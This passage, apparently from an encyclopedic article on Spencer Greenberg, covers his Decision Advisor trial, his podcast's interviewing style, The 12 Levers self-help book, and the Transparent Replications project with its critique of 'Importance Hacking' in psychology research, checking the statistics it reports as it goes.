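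These are weak reasons for keeping the two parts. The overall result was poor even though confidence rose. People who changed their minds were not a random group, so one can infer little about the calculation's effect from their later happiness. Travis M. and Greenberg also report that people who considered more options were slightly more satisfied, but that correlation (0.13) is close to zero, as is the one the full trial report gives between the number of options and the overall score (−0.05).

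They were also moved by emails from people who missed the tool and had found it helpful. That is understandable, but the trial had just shown that people can feel better about a decision right after using the tool without being happier with that decision months later. They deserve credit for publishing an embarrassing result at length and for not promising that the new version works, which only another trial could show.

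Travis M. and Greenberg would like to run a randomised trial of every tool but say the cost makes this impossible. The other trial they describe tested Daily Ritual, the habit program whose advantage had nearly vanished by the eighth week. For most of the 80 or so tools, the evidence consists of the research they are based on and testers' reactions.

### The podcast

*Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* began on 14 October 2020. In the first episode, *Learning and Goal-Setting* (2020), Greenberg talked to the entrepreneur and writer Michael Simmons. Muir (2020) announced the podcast the same day, saying it would favour ideas that people can apply immediately or that help them understand the world.

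Each guest brings four ideas to discuss. Simmons's were how much time to set aside for learning, how to convey ideas well, whether to set long-term goals, and whether fame is worth having. Greenberg prefers this to discussing a guest's new book, because authors tend to repeat what they have said on dozens of other shows. He also talks more than most hosts and thinks of an episode as something he and the guest build together.

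Josh Castle produced the podcast and introduced the episodes. He was also a guest on launch day, in *Forgiveness and E-Prime* (2020), and interviewed Greenberg for the 200th episode. Outside the podcast, he co-wrote the Decision Advisor trial. Ryan Kessler, previously the show's editor, is now listed as its producer.

The podcast averaged about three episodes every two weeks up to episode 51, *Educational Restructuring and Investing*, which came out on 18 June 2021, and then slowed to about one a week. The 100th episode followed in April 2022 and the 200th in March 2024. Podurama's *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* dates episode 277 to 27 August 2025, and Play Podcasts counted 311 episodes by about May 2026, with a median length of 78 minutes.

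There is no public figure for the podcast's audience size. Hachette Book Group places the show in the top 1% of podcasts worldwide, but most podcasts have very few listeners, so a show can rank that high with a modest audience. Rephonic's page *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* lists an average of 4.8 stars from 465 ratings. In a survey, listeners most often chose "lifelong learner" to describe themselves.

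In *Our 100th episode!* (2022), Greenberg told his interviewer Uri Bram, who works on the show, how he challenges guests. He said he is agreeable, in that he wants people to enjoy talking to him, but very sceptical of what they say. When he doubts a claim, he tries to be curious about it and asks how the guest came to believe it. If he has a counterargument, he offers it as a question, such as "What would you say to the argument that...?" He wants the guest to feel that they are looking for the truth together, because people who feel attacked defend themselves instead of thinking about the argument.

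Another rule he gave Castle in *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024) was to challenge the statement rather than the person. Greenberg recalled that when a guest cited a study with a remarkably large effect, he said the size of the effect made him trust the study less. This cast doubt on the result without questioning the guest's honesty. At a party, he asked a woman who practised astrology whether she would want to know if it didn't work. She said she would, and they had a good conversation about how to find out.

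Greenberg handles simple factual errors differently. He asks whether the guest is sure, the two stop to check, and they rerecord that part if the guest was wrong. This makes the episodes more accurate, but listeners don't learn how often a guest made mistakes.

Greenberg interviews gently, and he told Bram that many listeners had asked him to challenge guests more. He thinks it matters little whether listeners know his own opinion, as long as they hear enough to form theirs. That works for listeners who know the subject, but someone new to it may not notice a weak answer unless the host points it out.

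To improve as a host, Greenberg paid about 40 people to criticise his first recordings, invited more critics after another eight episodes, and asked guests for advice until they ran out of suggestions. He aims for listeners to end up with truer beliefs on average, since nobody can record 100 episodes without saying some false things. This is a sensible standard, but checking whether he meets it would require testing listeners' beliefs before and after they listen.

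### Artificial intelligence

Greenberg has discussed the future of AI in public since at least September 2011, when Danaylov interviewed him about the technological singularity and humanity's chances of surviving it. The singularity is a hypothetical point when machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Danaylov's written summary lists the topics but not Greenberg's answers.

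The podcast also regularly covers AI. In the 2021 episode *How to use your career to have a large impact*, Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed possible long-term outcomes and why it is important to get AI right. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, appeared in August 2025 to discuss "the most important century", his name for the argument that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history.

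These are the guests' views. Greenberg told Castle that he invites people whose ideas seem worth discussing, whether or not the ideas are correct, so his choice of guests shows that he takes the subject seriously but not that he agrees with them. His 2026 biography mentions no work on AI risk, and his own estimate of the danger is not well documented.

### The 12 Levers

*The 12 Levers*, which Greenberg wrote with the Australian clinical psychologist Jeremy Stevenson, went on sale in the United States on 28 July 2026. Its main claim is that nearly all psychological advice for improving one's life comes down to 12 strategies, or levers.

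Greenberg described the method in *A new rationalist self-improvement book*, a post on the EA Forum. He and Stevenson read more than 100 of the most popular self-help books and reviewed more than 20 types of therapy. They listed everything these sources recommended doing, then sorted the list into groups. Foresight Institute's *Spencer Greenberg On The only 12 proven self-help tools* puts the list at over 450 techniques from 100 books and 20 therapies, while Clearer Thinking's *Self-Help is Overwhelming. The 12 Levers Simplifies It* puts it at nearly 500 from 106 books and 23 therapies.

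The list shrank so much partly because authors often give an old technique a new name. Many therapies, for example, include some version of exposure under their own label. In exposure, a person who fears speaking to strangers does it repeatedly until the fear fades. Greenberg used exposure to overcome severe social anxiety. Mindfulness, or paying attention to the present without judging it, is also called "decentering" and "distancing", and therapists who practise acceptance and commitment therapy call mindfulness of thoughts "defusion".

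Spotting these repetitions is useful to someone choosing among self-help books, but it shows only that the techniques are similar, not that they work. A technique's appearance in many popular books doesn't show that it works either, since authors copy each other and readers can't easily tell what made them feel better.

The number 12 is also partly a matter of choice. In the same post Greenberg argues that people control only four things (their bodies, communication, thoughts and attention) and that every self-help technique uses at least one of them. By that reasoning, four groups would also cover every technique, and finer distinctions could produce 30. A good check would be to give the 500 techniques to several psychologists who had not seen the levers and compare the groups they made.

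Greenberg and Stevenson looked into the evidence that each lever works and found it very uneven. Greenberg considers exposure the best-supported treatment for anxiety. He also thinks strong research supports mindfulness and behavioural activation, in which depressed people schedule rewarding activities.

Cold showers and plunges did less well. Greenberg cites a 2025 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found lower stress 12 hours after cold exposure but not immediately after it, or at 1, 24 or 48 hours. Quality of life was better after 30 days of practice but not after 90. The most rigorous study of energetic breathing exercises found no advantage over ordinary breathing for stress or mood. Greenberg adds that most trials test several techniques together, so it is often unclear which ones helped. He also says researchers know little about which technique suits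 which person.

The marketing makes stronger claims than Greenberg's own account supports. The Australian publisher promises "simply twelve effective strategies", and the Foresight Institute calls the tools "proven" in its title. By Greenberg's account, some techniques have good evidence behind them, and the levers are a convenient way to organise the rest. The Decision Advisor is also a reason for caution about the book as a whole, because it too drew on well-supported ideas, yet people who used it were no happier with their decisions.

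Early reactions to the book came mostly from friendly interviewers and endorsers. Nick Gillespie of the American libertarian magazine *Reason* interviewed Greenberg two weeks before publication and introduced the book as perhaps the last self-help book anyone will need, which is close to the publisher's slogan. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, praised it as "a powerful toolkit". She and Greenberg had been guests on each other's podcasts, so her praise carries less weight than a review by an unconnected psychologist.

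## Transparent Replications and the idea of Importance Hacking

*The 12 Levers* and Clearer Thinking's tools rely on psychology research, and many published findings in the field have not held up when other researchers repeated the studies. In December 2022 Clearer Thinking launched Transparent Replications, which repeats new studies from leading journals soon after they come out. Metskas (2022) announced the project in *How to fix the replication crisis in psychology* and named Greenberg as its founder. Isaac Handley-Miner was its director by 2026. Team members can stay anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much Greenberg contributed to a given report. His clearest contributions are the original plan and the idea of Importance Hacking, his term for making a real, replicable finding look more valuable or more worthy of publication than it is.

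### The replication crisis

In the early 2010s, researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). (Metskas wrote that 40 of the 100 failed, which would mean 60% matched.) Other projects also found high failure rates, and the problem became known as the replication crisis.

Some published findings are flukes, especially when samples are small. Journals also prefer positive results, so readers may see the one study that found an effect and never hear of those that didn't. A third cause is p-hacking. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and most journals expect it to be below 0.05. A psychologist who gets 0.07 might remove an outlier, try a different measure or look only at women. As in the habit study, each extra test raises the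 risk of a false positive. In an interview soon after the launch, Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that most people who p-hack sincerely believe in their results.

Preregistration makes p-hacking harder, but only if someone compares the finished paper with the plan. Greenberg said in a 2024 interview that nobody holds researchers to their plans (*Spencer on The 80,000 Hours Podcast discussing money & happiness and hype*, released on his podcast, Clearer Thinking). He was more hopeful about Registered Reports, where a journal agrees to publish a study before the researchers collect any data, so they have no reason to prefer a positive result.

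Greenberg has also looked at whether a study's p-value predicts if it will replicate. He told 80,000 Hours that among 325 replications, about 72% succeeded when the original p-value was 0.01 or lower, and about 48% when it was higher. He chose 0.01 because it best separated the successes from the failures. Choosing a cut-off and measuring the gap on the same data tends to exaggerate the gap, the kind of problem his hold-out method is meant to catch.

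We should expect a gap in this direction even from honest research. Suppose a study measures an effect exactly right and gets p = 0.05. A second study of the same size will find a larger or smaller effect by chance, so it has only a 50% chance of reaching 0.05 again. If the first study got p = 0.01, the second has about a 73% chance of reaching 0.05. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence of p-hacking unless the new sample is much larger than the old one.

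Greenberg was unsure whether journals should require p-values below 0.01. He estimated that a researcher would need about 170 participants instead of 100 to detect a correlation of 0.2, and he thought some researchers would start gaming the new threshold.

### How a replication works

Transparent Replications covers *Nature*, *Science*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and *Psychological Science*. According to its *FAQ*, it repeats only very low-risk studies that adults can do on their own computers or phones. This excludes laboratory experiments and studies of children.

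Transparent Replications' *Our Replication Process* explains how the team chooses papers. Until August 2025, it aimed to cover every suitable paper in *Nature* and *Science*, and for each of its other three journals it drew one at random from the six newest suitable papers. This left too long a gap between a paper's publication and its replication. The team now takes the newest suitable *Nature* or *Science* paper from the past four months. If there isn't one, it takes the newest suitable paper from whichever of the other three journals is next in rotation. Both rules make it hard for the team to single out papers that look weak. But many papers contain several studies, and choosing among them is a judgement call. The team prefers studies that test a central claim and have unexpected results.

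The team first tries to reproduce the main results from the original data and code. It then builds its own version of the study and asks the original authors whether the two match. An outside ethics evaluator reviews the plan, and the team preregisters it before collecting new data. The authors see a draft of the report and can write a response, which the team publishes with the report. If the original design has a flaw so serious that new data would be misleading, the team skips the replication and explains the flaw.

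Greenberg argues for fast replications because earlier projects repeated studies that were already years old, which gave researchers little reason to change their current practices. If authors expect someone to check a paper within months, they may be more careful before submitting it. For this to work, the project has to check a lot of papers. The first three replications took about 40 hours each, and Greenberg hoped to publish more than 20 in the following 12 months. Three years after the launch, the team was still working on Report #14. With fewer than five reports a year across five journals, most authors have little reason to expect their paper to be checked.

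### The three ratings

Each paper gets up to five stars for transparency, replicability and clarity. Transparency covers whether the study materials, analysis code and data are available, and whether the researchers preregistered the study and followed their plan. Transparent Replications' *Our Transparency Ratings criteria* gives a preregistration score of 2 to a study without a plan, but only 1 to a study that ignored its plan without admitting it, because readers will wrongly think the analysis was fixed in advance.

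A study can get a high transparency rating without being preregistered. If the overall rating is the average of the four parts, as the published scores suggest, a study with everything public but no preregistration gets 4.25. Three of the first 12 papers got that score.

The replicability rating is the share of a study's main findings that replicated, so four out of five earns four stars. Many studies have a single main finding and can only score 0 or 5. The clarity rating measures how likely a reader is to accurately understand what the study did and found. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the team rates clarity by judging how far a paper's claims differ from what its statistics showed.

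### The first dozen reports

*Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* reviews the first 12 reports from Transparent Replications. One report covered two studies, and another had no replication because the original design was too flawed, so the team tried to replicate 12 studies in total. Ten of them (83%) replicated completely or mostly. Psychologists whom the team surveyed had predicted 55% for recent papers in top journals.

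If the true rate were 55%, 10 or more successes in 12 would happen about 4% of the time. That is some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 52% to 98%, which barely includes 55%.

The result also depends on how one counts. The two studies from the same paper both succeeded, so counting papers instead of studies gives nine out of 11. A score that high would occur about 7% of the time if the true rate were 55%. If every main finding has to recur, only seven of the 12 studies (58%) pass. That is a harsh standard for studies with several findings, and probably not what the experts had in mind, but it shows how much the word "mostly" affects the result.

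The experts' prediction was also less firm than it looks. Later in the same survey, they divided recent papers into four groups and put about 68% in the two groups that would replicate. At a true rate of 68%, 10 or more successes in 12 would happen about a fifth of the time, so that result would hardly be surprising. Fewer people answered the later question (103 instead of 144), though Transparent Replications' *Is Tackling “Importance Hacking” the Next Frontier in Improving Psychology Research?* suggests that the question may have made them think harder.

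The team found no clear case of p-hacking in the 12 papers. It blamed one of the two failures on low statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting the effect, and the other on an odd feature of the original sample. The team guesses that 40% of papers were seriously p-hacked 15 years ago. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 12 would be about 0.2%. The team gives 0.5%, from an approximation that works poorly for small samples. Both figures assume that the team would recognise p-hacking, which is difficult when a paper shows only the analyses its authors kept. Even with perfect detection, finding none in 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%.

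Preregistration proved less reliable than it looks. Five of the seven preregistered studies had undisclosed deviations from their plans, which were minor in one study, moderate in two and major in two. Since 2025 *Psychological Science* has checked papers for such deviations before publishing them, which may do more to change authors' behaviour than a few replications a year.

Clarity was the weakest area, averaging 3.1 stars against 4.1 for each of the other ratings. Eight papers had errors or imprecise descriptions, and the team considered three of these cases major. It found miscalculated variables, the wrong statistical tests and mistakes in key survey questions. Seven papers had some Importance Hacking, and three of these cases were serious. Only two papers had neither problem, so five must have had both. The study in Report #5 replicated fully but still got one star for clarity.

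### The SCORE comparison

A much larger project found a much lower replication rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) covers 164 papers that researchers had tried to replicate for SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. About 49% replicated, both overall and among the 58 psychology papers. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. If the true replication rate were 49%, Transparent Replications would have had less than a 2% chance of getting 10 or more successes in 12.

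But the two samples are very different. SCORE's papers came from 54 journals and appeared between 2009 and 2018, when preregistration was less common. Transparent Replications covers only studies that are cheap to run online, from recent papers in five of the most prestigious journals. Researchers who run studies online can afford large samples, and a replicator can recruit the same kind of people in the same way, so these studies may be unusually easy to replicate. SCORE also counted a replication as successful only if the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

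Psychology may have improved since 2018, which is the explanation the Transparent Replications team prefers, but the comparison can't separate it from the others. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year in the period they studied, and they warn that their results may not apply to later research. A fairer test would be to repeat online studies from the same five journals in, say, 2012, using the Transparent Replications procedure.

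Report #14 has since added another success, with five stars on all three ratings. It covers a study from a 2025 paper in *Psychological Science* on why people suspect election fraud. Participants watched the votes come in for an election supposedly held in Eastern Europe. The final count was the same for everyone, but the winner either led throughout or took the lead only at the end. They all then read about rumours of fraud, which officials denied. Participants who had seen the late lead rated manipulation as more likely than the others did, by 1.04 points on a 10-point scale in the original study (195 participants) and 1.14 points in the replication (364 participants).

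The late-lead version showed figures from Georgia's count in the 2020 presidential election in their real order, and the early-lead version roughly reversed them. The race therefore also looked closer throughout in the late-lead version, which might explain some of the difference. Transparent Replications' *Can the ‘Simplest Valid Analysis’ Improve Psychology Research?*, which also includes the report, points out that another of the paper's seven studies used nearly identical sequences and found a similar effect.

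### Importance Hacking

*Importance Hacking* (Greenberg, 2022) lists four ways a researcher can get into a top journal. The first three are discovering something valuable, committing fraud and p-hacking. The fourth, importance hacking, is finding something true but unimportant and describing it so that reviewers think it matters. Someone who repeats the study will probably get the same result, so replication alone can't expose the problem.

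He divides the practice into four types. In "hacking conclusions", researchers show one thing and claim another. He told 80,000 Hours about a paper that linked past trauma to exploring less. Participants played a game in which they could only pick another apple from the same tree or move to the next one, and those with a history of trauma stayed at a tree more often. The result may be real, but it is weak evidence of how people explore outside the game.

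"Hacking novelty" means making a familiar result sound new, often by giving it a new name. Some critics say this happened with "grit", which overlaps heavily with the much older concept of conscientiousness, though Greenberg considers the question unsettled. "Hacking usefulness" means presenting an effect as important when it is too small to matter. "Hacking beauty" means telling a tidy story by leaving out the results that don't fit.

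The 2024 interview includes a good example of why the size of an effect matters, though Greenberg did not call it Importance Hacking. Daniel Kahneman had found that people's day-to-day well-being stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, and another researcher, Killingsworth, had found that it kept rising. The two wrote a paper with Barbara Mellers and concluded that well-being generally keeps rising, by about the same amount each time income doubles. When Greenberg plotted their data, the line looked flat. Well-being rose by only about 4.5 points out of 100 between the lowest and highest incomes. The paper mentions how small the effect is, but a reader could easily remember only that richer people are happier.

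Most of these practices already had names. Greenberg connects the first type to overclaiming and poor validity (a measure's failure to capture what it is supposed to), and the third to the distinction doctors make between statistical and clinical significance. The fourth sometimes amounts to selective reporting, which is also a form of p-hacking. Greenberg added the observation that all of them help a weak paper get past reviewers. He predicted that if p-hacking becomes harder while the pressure to publish stays the same, researchers will do more Importance Hacking instead. Testing the prediction would require clarity ratings for older papers as well as new ones.

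The definition of Importance Hacking has since broadened. In 2022 Greenberg reserved the term for research of little or no value that gets published because reviewers misread it, and said that hype and overselling were much more general. Since May 2026 the project has used it for any real finding that researchers make look more valuable than it is, and has called the original idea "Importance-Hacked acceptances". The new definition is easier to apply, because nobody has to guess whether reviewers would have rejected a plainer version of the paper, but it makes Importance Hacking hard to distinguish from overselling.

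The experts estimated that 41% of recent papers in top journals make a real contribution and that more than a quarter were accepted because of Importance Hacking. They also rated Importance Hacking a more serious problem than p-hacking. The team had emailed over 2,500 psychologists and advertised the survey elsewhere, but only 210 people gave usable answers, and those who worry about research quality were probably more likely to reply. Most had also just learned the term from the team's definition.

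### How much depends on judgement

Anyone can check a transparency rating by looking for the data, and a replicability rating by analysing the new results the team publishes. Clarity ratings depend much more on opinion. Two careful readers can disagree about what a paper implies, how far a game resembles real life, or whether an effect is big enough to matter.

An example Greenberg gave to 80,000 Hours shows the difficulty. *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a widely reported paper, found that the views of economic elites and interest groups predicted which policies passed, while those of average citizens barely did. Greenberg noticed that all three together explained only 7% of the variation in outcomes, and concluded that the researchers had failed to explain why policies pass.

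That criticism goes too far, because a policy either passes or doesn't, and even a strong influence explains little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose elites favour half of all proposals, and that 53% of those pass, against 27% of the rest. Elite opinion would then explain only about 7% of the variation, but most people would think a gap of 26 percentage points important. Greenberg's other criticism is stronger. The "economic elites" were people at the 90th percentile of income, who are well off but not the people most readers would picture.

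The team's detailed reports let readers see the reasons for a low clarity rating, and the original authors can reply. Having several psychologists rate the same papers independently would also help. If their ratings often differed by two stars, the average of 3.1 would depend as much on who did the rating as on the papers themselves.

### The Simplest Valid Analysis

The project's main remedy is for researchers to always report the simplest analysis that properly tests their main claim. For a study comparing two groups, this might be a t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would normally produce. Researchers can still use a more complex model, but they should report both results and explain why they trust the complex one more.

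If the simple and complex analyses agree, readers can be more confident in the result. If they disagree, there may be a good reason, such as a complication in the data that the simple test ignores. But the researchers may also have tried the simple test first and dropped it when it didn't work, or the complex model may support a narrower claim than the one in the paper. The team developed the rule after running simple tests on several papers and getting results that didn't match the published ones. These mismatches led the team to serious mistakes in how the authors had used or interpreted their models.

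The rule is sensible and easy to follow, but it addresses only part of Importance Hacking. The most common problems in the first 12 papers were results that might not apply outside the study and a failure to consider other explanations. A t-test on data from the apple-picking game, for example, would not show whether the results apply to anything other than picking apples.

Two-thirds of the psychologists surveyed thought reviewers should generally ask for the simplest valid analysis when it is clear what that would be, and another 27% thought so for studies without preregistration. (The team's summary puts the total at 83%, which doesn't match these figures.) Only 18% said they would reject a paper for leaving it out, compared with 86% who would reject one for exaggerated claims.
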